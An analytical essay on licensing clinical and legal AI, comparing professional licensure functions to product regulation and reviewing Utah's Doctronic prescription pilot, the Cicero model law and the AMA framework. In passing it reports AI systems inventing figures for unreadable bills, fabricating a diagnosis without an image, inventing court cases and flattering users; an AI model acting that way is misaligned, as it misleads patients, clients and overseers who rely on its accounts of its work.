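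penalty > cost of prevention / chance of detection,

which here is £20 million. If the product makes a profit of £1 million a week, suspending sales for more than 20 weeks would have the same effect. Plausible errors that come without warning are harder to discover, so deterring them takes larger penalties. A start-up may not have £20 million, and a court can't collect more than the company has.

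The threat of a penalty also affects a company earlier than it affects a professional. A pharmacist's fear of losing her licence affects how she handles the prescription in front of her, while the threat of a fine affects a company's decisions about training, testing and release, months before any patient is involved. The threat of a fine therefore prevents only errors that the company can find in advance.

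The invented court cases are weak evidence that improvements by developers prevent more errors than fines on users do. The number of invented cases kept growing for years after courts began fining lawyers, and Charlotin attributes most of the recent decline to better models and tools.

### A proposal to license clinical AI

*Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar, Stern and colleagues, 2025) proposes licensing clinical AI much as American states license physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) currently regulates medical software as a device. That suits a program with one manufacturer and one narrow task, such as classifying lung lesions. But a system built on a language model may interpret test results, suggest doses and answer patients' questions. One company may have built the model, another adapted it and a third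 supplied plug-ins.

A table published by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, sets out the proposed scheme:

1. The system passes tests of predefined competencies.
2. It works under supervision in accredited "implementation centers", as a newly qualified doctor does in a residency.
3. Its licence states which functions it may perform, for which patients and with how much autonomy.
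4. Each health system decides which of those functions to allow locally, monitors the results and can switch the system off.
5. The system retakes updated tests every year, and a board reviews its clinical results.
6. The board hears complaints and can order fixes, impose probation, or suspend or revoke the licence. It also keeps a public database of disciplined models.

The idea of regulating AI much like human professionals is older than today's language models. The Regulatory Review's *Doctors or Devices?* (2018) describes a paper in which the law professor Jane Bambauer suggested this for medical AI.

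*Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence* (Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye, 2025), an editorial on the newer proposal, supports the analogy on the grounds that generative models are probabilistic and so may make errors analogous to human ones, such as lapses in judgment. This is only partly right, because models do make human-looking mistakes, but sometimes on questions that no competent person would get wrong. Each function of a licence therefore needs to be checked for what it assumes about people.

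### Entry exam

An entry exam tests whether a candidate knows enough, and examiners assume the candidate can do the easier parts of the job. Supporters of licensing AI disagree about whether it should have to pass the exams people take. Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published a licensing proposal in JAMA in April 2026. Bergman told Penn LDI that an AI system providing primary care would have to match or beat the median recent candidate on all three steps of the US medical licensing exam, and on any relevant specialist exams. In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, Bressman (2026) argues that passing such an exam is no longer a meaningful benchmark, because models can excel at it and still invent information, flatter users or give unpredictable answers.

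Bressman's argument is stronger. Leading models had nearly mastered the licensing questions by 2025, so the exam would keep out few current systems. Bergman's proposal depends mainly on the supervised stage that follows.

Testing before practice still makes sense, and AI is much easier to test than a person. At a minute each, 30,000 prescriptions would take a pharmacist 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work, while AI can process many of them at once. Before the AI is used with patients, a tester can give it a thousand variants of a prescription for a fatal overdose, then change one word and run them all again, whereas a pharmacist would remember the earlier cases.

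### Supervised practice

Supervised practice exposes weaknesses that the exam missed, and it teaches the trainee. Both depend on a supervisor who notices errors, and the teaching also depends on a trainee who learns from correction. Correcting an AI system's answer usually doesn't change the underlying model unless the developer collects the corrections and uses them in an update.

Another advantage of AI is that it can work on real cases while clinicians make their decisions without seeing its answers, so its errors can't hurt anyone. According to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), the FDA is considering this method, called shadow deployment, among others.

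Bergman would require the system to perform adequately on a set number of patients, with clinicians reviewing the cases. By the rule of three, 3,000 cases without a serious error would rule out an error rate above one in 1,000, but only if the reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice 60% of them, finding none rules out only rates above 3 / (0.6 × 3,000), or one in 600.

### Scope of practice

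A scope of practice limits professionals to tasks they have trained for, and relies on them to recognise cases outside that scope and refer them to someone else. For AI, software can enforce part of this limit. A system with no connection to the prescribing software can't issue a prescription, whatever a patient types.

Recognising when a case is beyond the system's limits is harder. Bergman describes a system that may take medical histories and recommend next steps but may not prescribe without a clinician, and that hands over any case that looks serious. A request for more indigestion tablets might come from someone with heart disease, and a system that misses this possibility won't hand the case over. The handover therefore needs its own test, using serious cases that seem routine at first.

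Scopes written for human professionals are also too broad for AI. A dermatologist's licence doesn't need to list moles and lesions separately, but when asked to diagnose each with no picture attached, Claude Opus 4.7 refused for one and invented a diagnosis for the other. An AI system's scope should list the kinds of request and image it accepts, and testers should sample each kind.

### Character checks

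Licensing boards look at criminal records and past discipline because they expect a dishonest person to be dishonest again. A new model has no such record, and an update can suddenly change its behaviour, but a board can ask whether the company behind it has hidden test results or ignored earlier incidents.

A tester can examine the system's conduct directly. The bookkeeping agent that invented figures for unreadable bills would have failed a simple honesty test, and a tester could repeat that test a thousand times with different bills.

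*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) asks whether an agent that broke a contract, perhaps by accident, should be permanently blacklisted. A permanent ban makes little sense if tests show that an update has removed the fault. But if the record of the breach applies only to one version, the company can escape it by changing the version number, so the record should follow both the product line and the company.

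### Continuing education

Continuing education relies on people keeping old skills while they learn new ones. A cardiologist who takes a course on a new drug can still read a date afterward, but an updated AI model may lose an ability it had before. Without updates, a model keeps its abilities, but its medical knowledge goes out of date. Counting hours of training is therefore pointless for AI, which has to be retested instead.

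### Duty to report incidents

Professionals can report only the errors they notice, and they may hide those that would get them into trouble. An AI system may give no sign of its error, as happened with the bookkeeping agent.

The duty must therefore fall on the developer and on the hospital or firm that uses the system. Bergman wants health systems to set up procedures for escalating problems and reporting harm. They should report to the regulator as well as to the supplier, whose revenue depends on the product staying in use. If the hospital keeps full logs, investigators who learn of one error can search every earlier case for similar ones, whereas a doctor can't remember every patient.

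### Who or what holds the licence

A physician who moves to another hospital or reads a new guideline is still the same person. An AI product combines a model, instructions, tools, data sources and settings, and a company can change any of them separately. Writers on licensing disagree about which part should be licensed:

- Under the scheme of Bressman and colleagues, the developer would get a licence for the base model, according to Trang (2025), in *FDA approval for AI isn’t working. What about medical licenses instead?*
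- Bergman would license a system for a defined scope in a particular setting, such as a rural clinic.
- Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) contrasts the American Medical Association (AMA), which would authorise an AI system to perform a clinical function, with a model state law that would license the company as a healthcare provider.
- *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) suggests credentials for specific workflows in which people use AI.

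Licensing only the base model is too broad, because the same model can get a question right or wrong depending on the rest of the prompt. If only the company is licensed, regulators have someone to fine, but the license doesn't identify what was tested.

The licence should therefore name both its holder and the exact configuration it permits. The holder has to be a person or company that can owe duties and pay damages. AI agents apparently can't count as agents in the ordinary legal sense, according to *Governing AI Agents* (2025). For example, a company might be licensed to supply version 4.1 of its software, with stated instructions and two named drug databases, to check repeat prescriptions in community pharmacies.

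A public register would not be enough to enforce this. The EU's database of high-risk AI systems records that a system exists and who provides it, but *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that the registration requirement doesn't link what the system does in operation to that record. The software would also have to log its configuration with every decision, so that investigators could tell which version approved a fatal dose.

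### Which changes should trigger a retest

The AMA wants the AI tools that health insurers use to review claims audited every year, and also after significant changes to the model, its training data or clinical guidelines. A system that treats patients should be retested after the same kinds of changes, and after changes to its instructions or tools. A workable rule would match the size of the retest to what the change could affect.

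| Change | Suggested retest |
|---|---|
| New model version | The full exam, then a period of shadow deployment |
| New instructions or a different reasoning effort | Every task family and all automatic-failure cases |
| New tool that looks up information | Cases that need the tool, including some where it fails or returns nothing |
| New tool that acts, such as one that sends prescriptions | The full exam and a new period of supervised practice |
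| New hospital or group of patients | A sample of local cases |
| New clinical guideline | The affected cases, with a new answer key |
| No known change | A small sample every day and the full exam every year |

The last row matters because US device rules require new checks only after a design change, but Lenz notes that performance can drift without any distinct change. The supplier also may not control the general model its product is built on. The law firm Katten (2026) reports that monitoring may need to cover that model too.

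A daily sample can be small. Suppose a hospital gives its system 200 new test cases a day and investigates whenever the system gets seven or more wrong. If the usual error rate is 1%, this rule will cause a false alarm less than twice a year. If the rate jumps to 5%, the hospital will find out on the first day nearly nine times in ten.

When a new version arrives, the tester should run both versions on the same cases. Suppose the old one fails 60 of 3,000 cases, and the new one passes 40 of those but fails 12 that the old one passed. The error rate has fallen from 2% to about 1.1%, but a pharmacist should still read the 12 new failures before the pharmacy switches, because staff may have learned to watch for the old errors but haven't seen the new ones.

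Frequent updates could still overwhelm a licensing board. Device regulation partly addresses this problem with the predetermined change control plan, in which a company states in advance what it intends to change, how it will test each change and what result would stop the release. Once the regulator accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again.

### Discipline and retraining

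A board that sends a surgeon on a course hopes that the surgeon will apply the lesson in similar cases. When a board orders a fix to an AI, it can check whether the fix worked by rerunning the case that went wrong along with hundreds of variants. It should also rerun unrelated cases, because a fix can create new errors.

Bressman and colleagues would also let the board require extra guardrails. Guardrails such as the pharmacy's database lookup can work even if the model keeps making the error.

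### Suspending a system with thousands of copies

Suspending one physician protects that physician's patients, and colleagues can take over. If a hospital suspends an AI system because of a fault in the model, identical copies elsewhere will keep making the same error. But if the fault is in that hospital's own instructions or database, a national suspension would deprive other patients of a working system. Investigators can find out where the fault is by running the failed case in each hospital's configuration. The suspension should then cover every configuration that has the same fault.

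Suspending an AI system nationwide could itself do serious harm. If one system handled a third of a country's repeat prescriptions, switching it off would leave many patients waiting for medicine. The regulator would hesitate to suspend it, and a company that knew this would have less to fear. One solution is to keep the last approved version ready to replace a bad update, so that users lose only the update's improvements. If only one function is faulty, the regulator can also suspend that function alone.

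Neither option helps if the fault was in the system from the start and affects everything it does. Hospitals therefore need enough staff who can still do the work without the system. Bressman warns that clinicians who rely on AI may lose skills or never acquire them, so suspending a system could become impractical after years of use.

### Personal liability and insurance

Personal liability gives a professional a financial reason to take care, and it compensates people who get hurt. Bressman and colleagues would divide it according to the system's autonomy. For higher-risk functions, or under a restricted licence, the supervising clinician and the institution would be liable. As the system gained autonomy, for example on lower-risk functions, liability would pass to the developer. EU law does not directly scale liability to a system's autonomy in this way, according to *Will AI Replace Physicians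 in the Near Future?*

An AI system's level of autonomy doesn't always show who could have prevented an error. If an AI scribe omits a patient's jaw pain, the doctor who heard about it could have corrected the note. If an update makes the software misread one type of scan, the supervising clinician may have had no way to know. *Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care Delivery* would place liability with whoever is best able to reduce the risk. That gives better incentives, though courts would have to decide who that is case by case.

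*Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* raises another possibility, a credential that makes its holder strictly liable for any AI output they sign, even if they took all reasonable care. This would put a person whose career is at stake back in charge of each decision. But careful professionals might refuse to sign, because they would also be liable for errors nobody could have seen.

Clear rules on liability would allow a working insurance market for AI to develop, according to Medical Dialogues. Shared errors make AI harder to insure. Suppose 1,000 clinicians each have a 1% chance of causing a £100,000 claim in a year. If their errors are independent, the insurer pays about £1 million a year and almost never more than £2 million. Now suppose all 1,000 rely on the same model, which has a 1% chance each year of a fault that causes a £100,000 claim against every one of them. The insurer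 then pays nothing in most years and £100 million in about one year out of 100. The average is still £1 million a year, but the insurer needs about 50 times as much in reserve.

Insurers would therefore charge higher premiums than they would for equally accurate people, or limit the payout. With that much at stake, they would also have a strong reason to demand good tests, which could partly make up for the fact that the system itself can't be deterred.

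### Interview, work sample, references and probation

An interview lets an employer judge a person's knowledge, motivation and manner from an hour's conversation. It relies on inferring some abilities from others, so a fluent AI system will tend to get more credit than it deserves. The employer would do better to interview the supplier and ask what changed in the last update, which errors other customers have reported and whether the employer can keep the old version.

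Work samples carry over best. A law firm may ask a human applicant to draft one letter, because a longer unpaid test would be unfair, but it can ask an AI system to draft 500, including some easy ones and some with a missing attachment. The firm should use its own documents and the exact configuration that its staff will use.

A reference is useful because the applicant is the same person who did the earlier job. A reference for an AI system can be better in one respect, because another hospital may have used an identical copy for a year. But that hospital's patients, instructions and tools may differ. Bergman cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns of a dangerous reaction to infection, as a lesson that good results reported by a vendor don't guarantee good results in a hospital's own patients. *An Economy of AI Agents* raises the idea of agents trading their records in a "market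 for reputation". An employer would learn little about a system from a record that a company could buy.

Probation lets an employer watch a new employee at work and dismiss them easily. An employer can start an AI system in shadow deployment and switch it off at any time, because it has no employment rights. A person's probation ends because the employer expects them to stay much the same, but an AI system's probation should start again after any change that could affect most of its work.

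### The case for regulating AI as a product

*Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care Delivery* rejects medical licences for products that practise independently. It agrees with Bressman and colleagues that existing FDA procedures are poorly suited to complex, fast-changing software, but it recommends new, voluntary procedures for software rather than licences. *The history of state preemption and medical device regulation* also favours federal product regulation. Oversight of purely autonomous software would continue throughout its life, and the developer would be responsible for monitoring it after release, with hospitals and clinicians where appropriate.

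The product view fits several facts about AI. A company designs the system, decides when to release it and can repair every copy, as a carmaker can recall a model with faulty brakes. *An Economy of AI Agents* points out that regulators can test cars and medicines without access to the manufacturers' internal processes. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) stresses that AI agents are software and discusses product liability for them.

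Licensing has an advantage when a system can do many jobs, because a manufacturer can't test every use of a general assistant before selling it. A licence can start with a few supervised functions and add others as evidence accumulates. At the local stage, a hospital can withhold a function that the national licence permits if the system has problems with the hospital's own patients or records.

But product regulators can adopt these features. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper that proposed competency tests, modelled partly on medical training, for generative AI devices. Lenz says the proposed tests "essentially describe verification and validation", the engineering terms for checking that a product meets its specification and its users' needs.

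Much of the remaining disagreement is about who should regulate AI systems. In the United States, the federal government regulates medical devices and the states license practitioners, so calling an AI system a practitioner could give the states more power over it. To avoid 50 separate applications, Bressman and colleagues would keep the FDA's role before release and create a federal licensing board, while state medical boards could handle discipline. Rittenberg and colleagues expect some central regulation will still be necessary, and they doubt that a board with enough AI expertise is achievable yet.

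Product regulation is a better starting point for AI than licensing, because it already puts the main duties on the company and has a procedure for withdrawing identical copies. Regulators should add two parts of licensing to it: supervised practice and local permission.

| Function | What it relies on in people | Verdict for AI | Main change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry exam | Hard questions imply easy ones | Transfers with changes | Add easy and dangerous cases, with many runs |
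| Supervised practice | Supervisors notice errors and trainees learn | Transfers with changes | Start with shadow deployment and measure how many errors reviewers catch |
| Scope of practice | People recognise their limits | Transfers with changes | Enforce limits in software and test handovers |
| Character checks | Past conduct predicts future conduct | Fails for the system | Check the company and test the system's conduct |
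| Continuing education | Old skills survive new learning | Fails | Retest after changes and at regular intervals |
| Duty to report incidents | People notice and admit errors | Fails for the system | Put the duty on the developer and the user |
| Discipline and retraining | People apply the lesson elsewhere | Transfers with changes | Rerun the failed case, its variants and unrelated cases |
| Suspension | Colleagues can take over | Transfers with changes | Cover every affected copy and keep a fallback |
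| Personal liability | Fear of loss encourages care | Fails for the system | Hold liable whoever could have prevented the error |
| Insurance | Claims are mostly independent | Transfers with changes | Hold reserves for many claims at once |
| Interview | One ability indicates others | Fails | Question the supplier |
| Work sample | A small sample represents the job | Transfers | Use a larger sample and the exact configuration |
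| References | The same person did the earlier job | Transfers with changes | Match the version, instructions, tools and type of client |
| Probation | People stay much the same afterwards | Transfers with changes | Start again after major changes |

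## Current proposals and rules for licensing AI

Several governments and professional bodies are writing rules for AI that does licensed work, mostly in American medicine. State legislators introduced more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026, and 33 had become law by the end of July, according to *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026).

Four schemes take different approaches to licensing AI. Utah lets the company Doctronic renew prescriptions with AI under a temporary agreement. The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, has written a model law for other states to copy. The American Medical Association (AMA) published a framework in October 2026 for AI that takes over clinical functions. In England, the solicitors' regulator has authorised a law firm built around AI.

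| Scheme | What it licenses | What evidence earns the licence | Who answers for an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah's agreements | One company's product, for set tasks | A reviewed proposal, then agreement with physicians on real cases | The company, and a physician whose name is on each prescription |
| Cicero Institute's model law | A company | Results over two years that match a prudent clinician's | The company, at first with a cap on some damages |
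| AMA framework | One clinical function of an AI system | Evidence before use and performance afterwards | Developer, health system and physician, each for what they control |
| English law firm | A firm | The regulator's review of the firm's safeguards | The firm and its solicitors |

Whether a scheme would expose an error that no competent professional would make depends on details that don't fit in a table.

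### Utah's prescription renewals

The Utah Legislature allows the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to sign agreements that let a company use AI despite a rule that might otherwise prevent it. The agency that regulates the profession must also sign. Each agreement covers one company, one product and one set of tasks, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. An agreement lasts up to 12 months, with at most two extensions of 12 months, and the office can end it at any time.

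Doctronic's service opened in January 2026. A patient picks a medicine from a list of about 190, answers a few questions and pays $4, as Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes. The AI can only repeat what a doctor has already prescribed, and the list contains no controlled drugs. The agreement, which the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) published, requires Doctronic to tell users that they are dealing with generative AI. The system is meant to gain independence in three stages:

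1. Doctronic's physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before anything goes to a pharmacy.
2. They review the next 1,000 after the prescription has gone out.
3. The AI then works alone and calls a clinician when its own rules require it. Physicians check a random sample of about 10%, according to Mondaq's *The chatbot will see you now*.

The office originally let the AI leave the first stage after 250 prescriptions in total, little more than one for each drug on the list. Counting each group separately is an improvement, because good results on blood pressure tablets are weak evidence about thyroid medicine.

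The review can still miss rare errors. Suppose the AI makes an absurd error on one request in 1,000. The first 250 requests in a group have a 22% chance of including at least one, and the first 1,250 have a 71% chance. In the third stage, an average of nine patients would get a wrong renewal before the sample included one. All three figures hold only if the physician notices every error.

In early November 2026, Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot in Utah was still in its first stage, with a clinician authorising every request. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the company's own physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Doctronic has also claimed 97% agreement and no adverse events.

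Journalists in Utah later obtained the data Doctronic had reported to the state, and Nonalgorithmic summarises their findings. The AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests from January to September. If only completed renewals count towards the 250, at most two groups of medicines could have reached that number. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the company's figures for the state. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI and the case raised safety concerns. If the reviewers looked only at completed renewals, that is more than 2% of them. The count alone can't show whether a competent doctor would have made the same errors, and there is no comparable figure for doctors' own renewals.

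The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months into the pilot, is more reassuring. Doctronic rated its disagreements with clinicians as minor-to-moderate risks at most. Outside testers who attacked the system found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely.

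Doctors' organisations remain unconvinced. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that members of the state's medical licensing board first heard of the programme from the news, and that 11 of them asked the state in March to halt it. In April the board recommended suspending it, arguing that a renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment. The American College of Physicians (2026) asked the board in a June letter to push for strong safeguards. Supporters reply that many patients struggle to see a clinician just to renew a prescription. The office says it doesn't yet have robust evidence of benefits, though users have praised features such as round-the-clock service.

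Some drugs on the list, such as the thyroid drug levothyroxine, are safe only with blood tests. Researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine found nothing in the public documents to show that the AI has access to test results or doctors' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they wrote. If the reviewing physician sees only the patient's answers, the physician will also miss problems that appear only in those records.

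The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether to require that the AI have access to the patient's health record, and compared the information available to the AI with what clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription. This is the right comparison because, if doctors often renew levothyroxine without looking at a blood test, an AI that does the same is making an error that human doctors also make, though it may still harm the patient.

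Critics also doubt that an injured patient could easily get compensation. The office points out that a licensed physician's name is on every prescription, that companies must carry malpractice insurance or self-insure, and that patients keep their usual legal remedies. But Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) noted in March that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability. The JAMA Internal Medicine researchers reported in August that the terms cap damages and require individual arbitration. The office's guidance says companies cannot broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, but it may still allow a cap.

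Utah is nevertheless expanding the programme. In October it approved three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026). The office's guidance also covers a service from Nolla Health that can diagnose mild acne and treat it with approved creams. An AI system can fail in more ways when diagnosing a patient than when renewing a prescription, because no doctor has already decided what is wrong.

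### Utah's draft law on clinical AI

On 24 November 2026 the office published draft language for a permanent law, which a legislator plans to introduce in 2027. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes the draft's three classes of AI. An assistive system makes suggestions and takes no clinical action until a clinician decides. A directive system acts under an approved written protocol, and a clinician reviews the action later. An integrated autonomous system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review. Systems in the last two classes could operate only under a temporary agreement like Doctronic's.

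The draft's definition of meaningful review is its most useful part for catching strange errors. A clinician must look at each patient's output before it reaches the patient, and must be able to change or reject it. Checking only a sample, or checking afterwards, would not count. Nor would a review count if the clinician was too rushed or overloaded to judge the output properly, or lacked the information to do so. Doctronic's second and third stages would therefore not qualify, and its first stage might not either if the physicians lack the blood tests they need.

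Hospitals would have to record which version of each AI tool they run, which patients they use it on, and who is told when it fails. These records would help investigators trace an error to a particular version, but they would not reveal an error nobody had noticed.

The draft would also presume that a clinician who acted on a wrong output met the standard of care if nothing the system showed could reasonably have revealed the mistake. A radiologist who signed a diagnosis when there was no X-ray would get no protection, because any radiologist could have checked. A doctor who was not at the consultation and relied on a fluent note that left out the patient's jaw pain would probably be protected. The presumption does not protect the hospital or the developer. It creates an awkward incentive, because clinicians have a stronger defence when the system shows them less of its evidence.

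When a system acts before a clinician reviews its output, whoever controls it could be sued for malpractice as a health care provider. That includes the developer and anyone who can configure the system or switch it off. A patient could recover the full amount from any one of them. Nonalgorithmic points out that a hospital might also count as a controller.

Juries would decide what a reasonable clinician should have noticed, and published error rates may influence them. Nonalgorithmic cites an experiment in which 652 adults read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. The share who sided with the patient was 56.3% when the case involved no AI and 72.9% when an AI had flagged the bleed. It fell to 48.8% when participants also learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. Clinicians who disagree with an AI system therefore have a personal reason to want its error rates measured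 and published.

### The Cicero Institute's model law

The Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) would create a new type of health care provider, a company that delivers clinical services through AI. Legislators introduced earlier versions in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, but neither passed. Version 2.0 appeared on 17 August and version 2.1 on 25 September. The main licence terms in Nonalgorithmic's summary of version 2.1 match those of version 2.0. The Iowa bill and ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act* use the same name for the new provider as the Cicero Institute's act. ALEC, a group that adopts model policies for state legislators, posted its draft for debate.

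A company would get its licence in four steps:

1. It applies with proof of malpractice insurance, a bond of at least $50,000 and, if its AI will act on patients, a physician as medical director. Anyone who owns 10% or more of the company undergoes a criminal background check.
2. The state has 30 days to check that the application is complete and usually another 90 days to decide. If it misses the deadline, the company gets a temporary provisional licence by swearing that it meets the requirements.
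3. A provisional licence normally lasts two years. The state can limit the number of patients, the locations and the conditions treated, and can require physicians to confirm a set number of decisions.
4. The company gets a full licence if its performance at least matches that of "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider" and meets the other published benchmarks. It can apply early if its results are clearly good enough.

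Like the British rule for driverless cars, the benchmark uses a careful professional instead of an average one. But it concerns competence, accuracy and safety outcomes, which a regulator could measure with averages. A system that outperformed prudent doctors on 1,000 patients could pass even if it had twice based a treatment on a scan that didn't exist. Under a stricter clause, an act is within the company's scope of practice only if it meets the standard of care for that specific task, so each of those two treatments would be a breach. A state could punish the company once it found out, but the entry requirements would not have led the state to look for such errors.

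The reporting rules are better suited to finding such errors. Companies must report serious near misses and malfunctions as well as injuries, and submit annual performance figures. They must also keep an unalterable copy of each version's logic for two years so investigators can replay a decision. However, this rule exempts components the company cannot access, such as another firm's general-purpose language model. Investigators might therefore be unable to replay the component most likely to have fabricated the scan.

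Adding a stricter test later would be difficult. Any rule that materially restricts what licensed companies may do, or creates a new barrier to entry, needs a two-thirds vote of a nine-member advisory board, or six votes. Four members are licensed clinicians, one represents the public, and the other four, who may be experts in health technology or AI, could block the rule on their own. The regulator would also have to show substantial evidence of a risk to patients, which is hard to do for an error nobody has looked for.

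A weak test in one state could also affect patients elsewhere. A state would normally have to recognise a company's unrestricted licence from another state with similar rules, without requiring a new provisional period. If the first state had missed a fault in the model, every copy used in the second state would have it too.

The case for the law rests on access to care. The Cicero Institute's summary, also titled *The AI Clinical Services Act*, argues that patients wait months for specialists while consumer apps give medical advice with no oversight. A licensed company would at least have insurance and a regulator. The summary calls the scheme "Safety First".

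Nonalgorithmic replies that several provisions mainly serve AI companies. During the provisional period, the law would cap damages for pain and suffering, except in cases such as gross negligence. Medical directors would not be liable merely because they hold that position, and no other licensing board could restrict the use of these services. Nonalgorithmic also objects that a board can question a licensed physician about a decision, but this licence would bind a company whose software made the decision. Investigators could rerun the software instead, but only if the company has kept a working version.

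### The AMA and the state medical boards

The AMA's framework uses "licensure" more narrowly. Nonalgorithmic reports that a footnote defines it as authorisation for an AI system to work in a defined clinical capacity, "not licensure to practice medicine". The framework's main principle is that a system should earn clinical authority through evidence and keep it through performance. Testing for absurd errors would fit this principle, but a good average result could also satisfy it.

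Authorising one function at a time lets a regulator withdraw a faulty function without stopping the system's other work. It also makes testing easier, because a tester can list the ways a single task can go wrong.

On 29 October the AMA followed with a brief proposing that liability depend on each party's authority, access to information and ability to prevent harm. Developers would be responsible for the design, health systems for how they use the AI, and physicians for the judgment they can meaningfully exercise. When an update causes an error that no clinician could see, the developer would presumably bear most of the liability.

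In November the AMA took a firmer public position. An AMA article is titled *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI*, and an AMA press release describes a clear line between AI as a supporting tool and the practice of medicine. The AMA represents doctors, who would have to compete with licensed AI. The Cicero Institute anticipates this conflict in its draft, which states that regulation should not protect the economic interests of traditional health professions. Both sides therefore have a financial interest in where the line is drawn.

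State medical boards have not settled the question. Their national association, the Federation of State Medical Boards, published a joint report with the AMA on 12 November. The report concludes that today's licensing and liability rules were not designed for AI, according to *美國醫學會攜手監管機構 啟動醫療AI法律責任與執照規範改制*, a news article from Taiwan (葉, 2026). It calls for clinical guidelines, a legal boundary between assisting a doctor and practising medicine, and changes to malpractice law. The Federation plans to publish draft guidance for comment in December 2026 and vote on it in April 2027.

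Some academics, Bergman, Emanuel and Wachter, want Congress to move the decision to the national level by creating an Office of Clinical AI Oversight in the federal health department, Penn LDI reports. A single office could build a large set of secret test cases, which would be a heavy burden for 50 states to build separately. But a fault that its test missed would reach patients across the country.

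### Learner plates in Britain and bans in seven states

*Regulating Medical AI Like Learner Drivers* (Yesil, 2026) describes a UK commission's proposal in September to give medical AI the equivalent of the red L that British learner drivers display on their cars. A product would receive provisional authorisation, have to work well in real clinics under strict limits, and be monitored for as long as anyone used it. The main argument is that a tool that works in a teaching hospital can fail in a rural clinic.

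Yesil, a doctor who works on medical AI, supports the idea but doubts that hospitals can do the monitoring. The National Health Service has old computer systems and too few staff, so useful tools could remain provisional indefinitely. Tracking average accuracy would reveal a gradual decline, but an absurd error on one patient in 5,000 would barely change the average. Finding such errors would require staff to report strange outputs individually and someone to collect the reports from every hospital that uses the product.

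Other governments bar AI from certain work. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. In Illinois, only licensed professionals may provide therapy, and they may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions (Holland & Knight, 2025). Such a ban requires no test and, if people comply, prevents ordinary errors as well as strange ones. But the state also gets no evidence about how safe the banned service is, and some patients may turn to an unsupervised general chatbot.

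### Legal services

American states forbid people without a law licence to practise law, though their definitions of legal practice vary. These rules determine who may do legal work but include no measure of how well software does it. Consumer protection law has partly filled this gap. In February 2025 the Federal Trade Commission finalised an order requiring DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", to pay $193,000. The commission alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer.

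England and Wales restrict fewer activities. Anyone may sell general legal advice there, but conducting a court case for someone else requires authorisation. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses a language model to help businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. The regulator hoped such firms would make legal help quicker and cheaper. It authorised the firm, not the model, and the firm's named solicitors are accountable for what the system produces.

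The regulator guarded against one error that no competent lawyer would make, inventing a court decision, by barring Garfield's system from proposing case law. This restriction does clients little harm because simple debt claims rarely depend on precedent. The system also needs the client's approval before each step, but this is a weaker safeguard because a shop owner can confirm the amount of a debt but may not notice that a letter cites the wrong deadline.

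### Testing with fictional patients

The medical schemes rely mostly on monitoring how AI handles real patients, who seldom present the cases in which it would make absurd errors. Regulators could add fictional cases. Utah's office could send Doctronic requests to renew a drug that doesn't exist, a dose a thousand times too high, or another person's prescription. It would pair each request with a similar but ordinary one that the system should approve.

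Doctronic checks patients' identities, so it would have to give test requests a way into the system that real patients use. The office should keep the cases secret and send new ones after every update. If it sent 300 fictional requests of one kind and the AI handled them all correctly, it could rule out a failure rate above about 1% on such requests. Those 300 would have added about 13% to the number of requests Doctronic received in nine months.

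During the first stage, the same requests could also test the reviewers. If Doctronic's physicians received the AI's wrong recommendations unlabelled among their normal work, the office would learn what share they catch. That would help it decide whether to let a group of medicines move to the second stage, where nobody checks a renewal before it reaches the pharmacy.
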